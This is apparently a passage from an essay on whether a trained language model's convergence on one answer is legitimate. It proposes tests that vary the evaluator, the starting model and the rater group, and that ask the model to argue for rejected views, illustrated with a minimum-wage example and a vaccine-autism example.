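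The inequality question has no such point of near-universal agreement. Better evidence could narrow the dispute about which policies work, but people would still weigh equality, growth and personal freedom differently. If a model always recommends the minimum wage, its consistency needs a better justification than the survey's 55 per cent or the policy's prominence in the pretraining text.

Some people argue that schools should stop requiring the measles vaccine because they believe it causes autism. Large studies have found no such link. A model should say so every time, and this convergence is legitimate because presenting the claim as one of two reasonable views would be false balance. Correcting the error removes one argument against the requirement, but people who accept the evidence can still disagree about the policy because they differ on how far a school may override a parent's wishes.

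### Tests for legitimate convergence

A developer who claims that a model has converged on a better answer can check for other explanations with four tests that follow from the objections above: changing the evaluator, changing the starting model, changing the group of raters, and asking the model for the rejected views. The table gives predictions for the three cases, not experimental findings.

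| Test | Blogger: be honest | Inequality: raise the minimum wage | Vaccine: no link with autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the evaluator | Probably survives | Probably depends on the rubric | Survives if the evaluator checks the evidence |
| Change the starting model | Probably survives | May follow the starting proportions | Survives if the reward favours accuracy |
| Change the rater group | Probably survives | Probably changes | May fail among people who believe the claim |
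| Ask for a rejected view | Explains the pressure to praise the dress | Makes a good case for each other option | Explains why people believe the claim and why it is wrong |

Researchers could change the evaluator by scoring the same answers with a different rubric, a judge from another model family, and human experts. A preference that appears under only one of these may reflect that evaluator's biases. The model judges should differ in more than their developer, since models from different companies can share training data and errors.

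Changing the starting model tests whether an answer dominates after training because it was already common. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to recommend the minimum wage over education by 55 to 20, and another to recommend education by the same margin, then train both with the same reward. If the judge scored education 0.05 higher, as in the earlier example, the optimum for the first copy would still favour the minimum wage at β = 0.1, while the optimum for the second would favour education by 4.5 to 1. Because the dominant answer would depend on the starting model, its dominance would not show that it is better.

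At β = 0.01, both copies would overwhelmingly favour education. The result would hold for both starting models even though it depended on a tiny difference in one judge's scores. Researchers therefore need to vary the judge as well as the starting model.

For the rater test, they would fit separate reward models to people with different politics, nationalities or experience of the issue. Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people who usually disagree. Sorensen and colleagues point to Twitter's Community Notes, which uses this kind of agreement to moderate misinformation.

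Which essay wins can also depend on how raters' scores are combined. Suppose one essay scores 9 with 80 per cent of raters and 2 with the rest, while another scores 7 with everyone. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 7.6 against 7. The second wins by 7 to 6.7 under the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the simple average to one based only on the least satisfied person. If an essay wins under the average but loses when dissatisfied raters count for more, the result depends on a choice about fairness.

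None of these changes can prove that an answer is right. Even with all of them in place, a prejudice that every available rater shares would remain, and misinformed raters could still reject a true claim. In a factual dispute, evidence should count for more than raters' votes.

The last test is whether a trained model can still argue for views it does not recommend. Researchers would ask it for the strongest case for such a view, have people who hold the view judge whether the case is accurate and complete, and check that the model does not end with its usual verdict. Dierking and colleagues' models increasingly failed to follow opposing principles as training continued, so developers cannot assume that a model keeps this ability. Even a model that passes should tell users when careful people disagree, because users who do not know that another view exists have no reason to ask for it.
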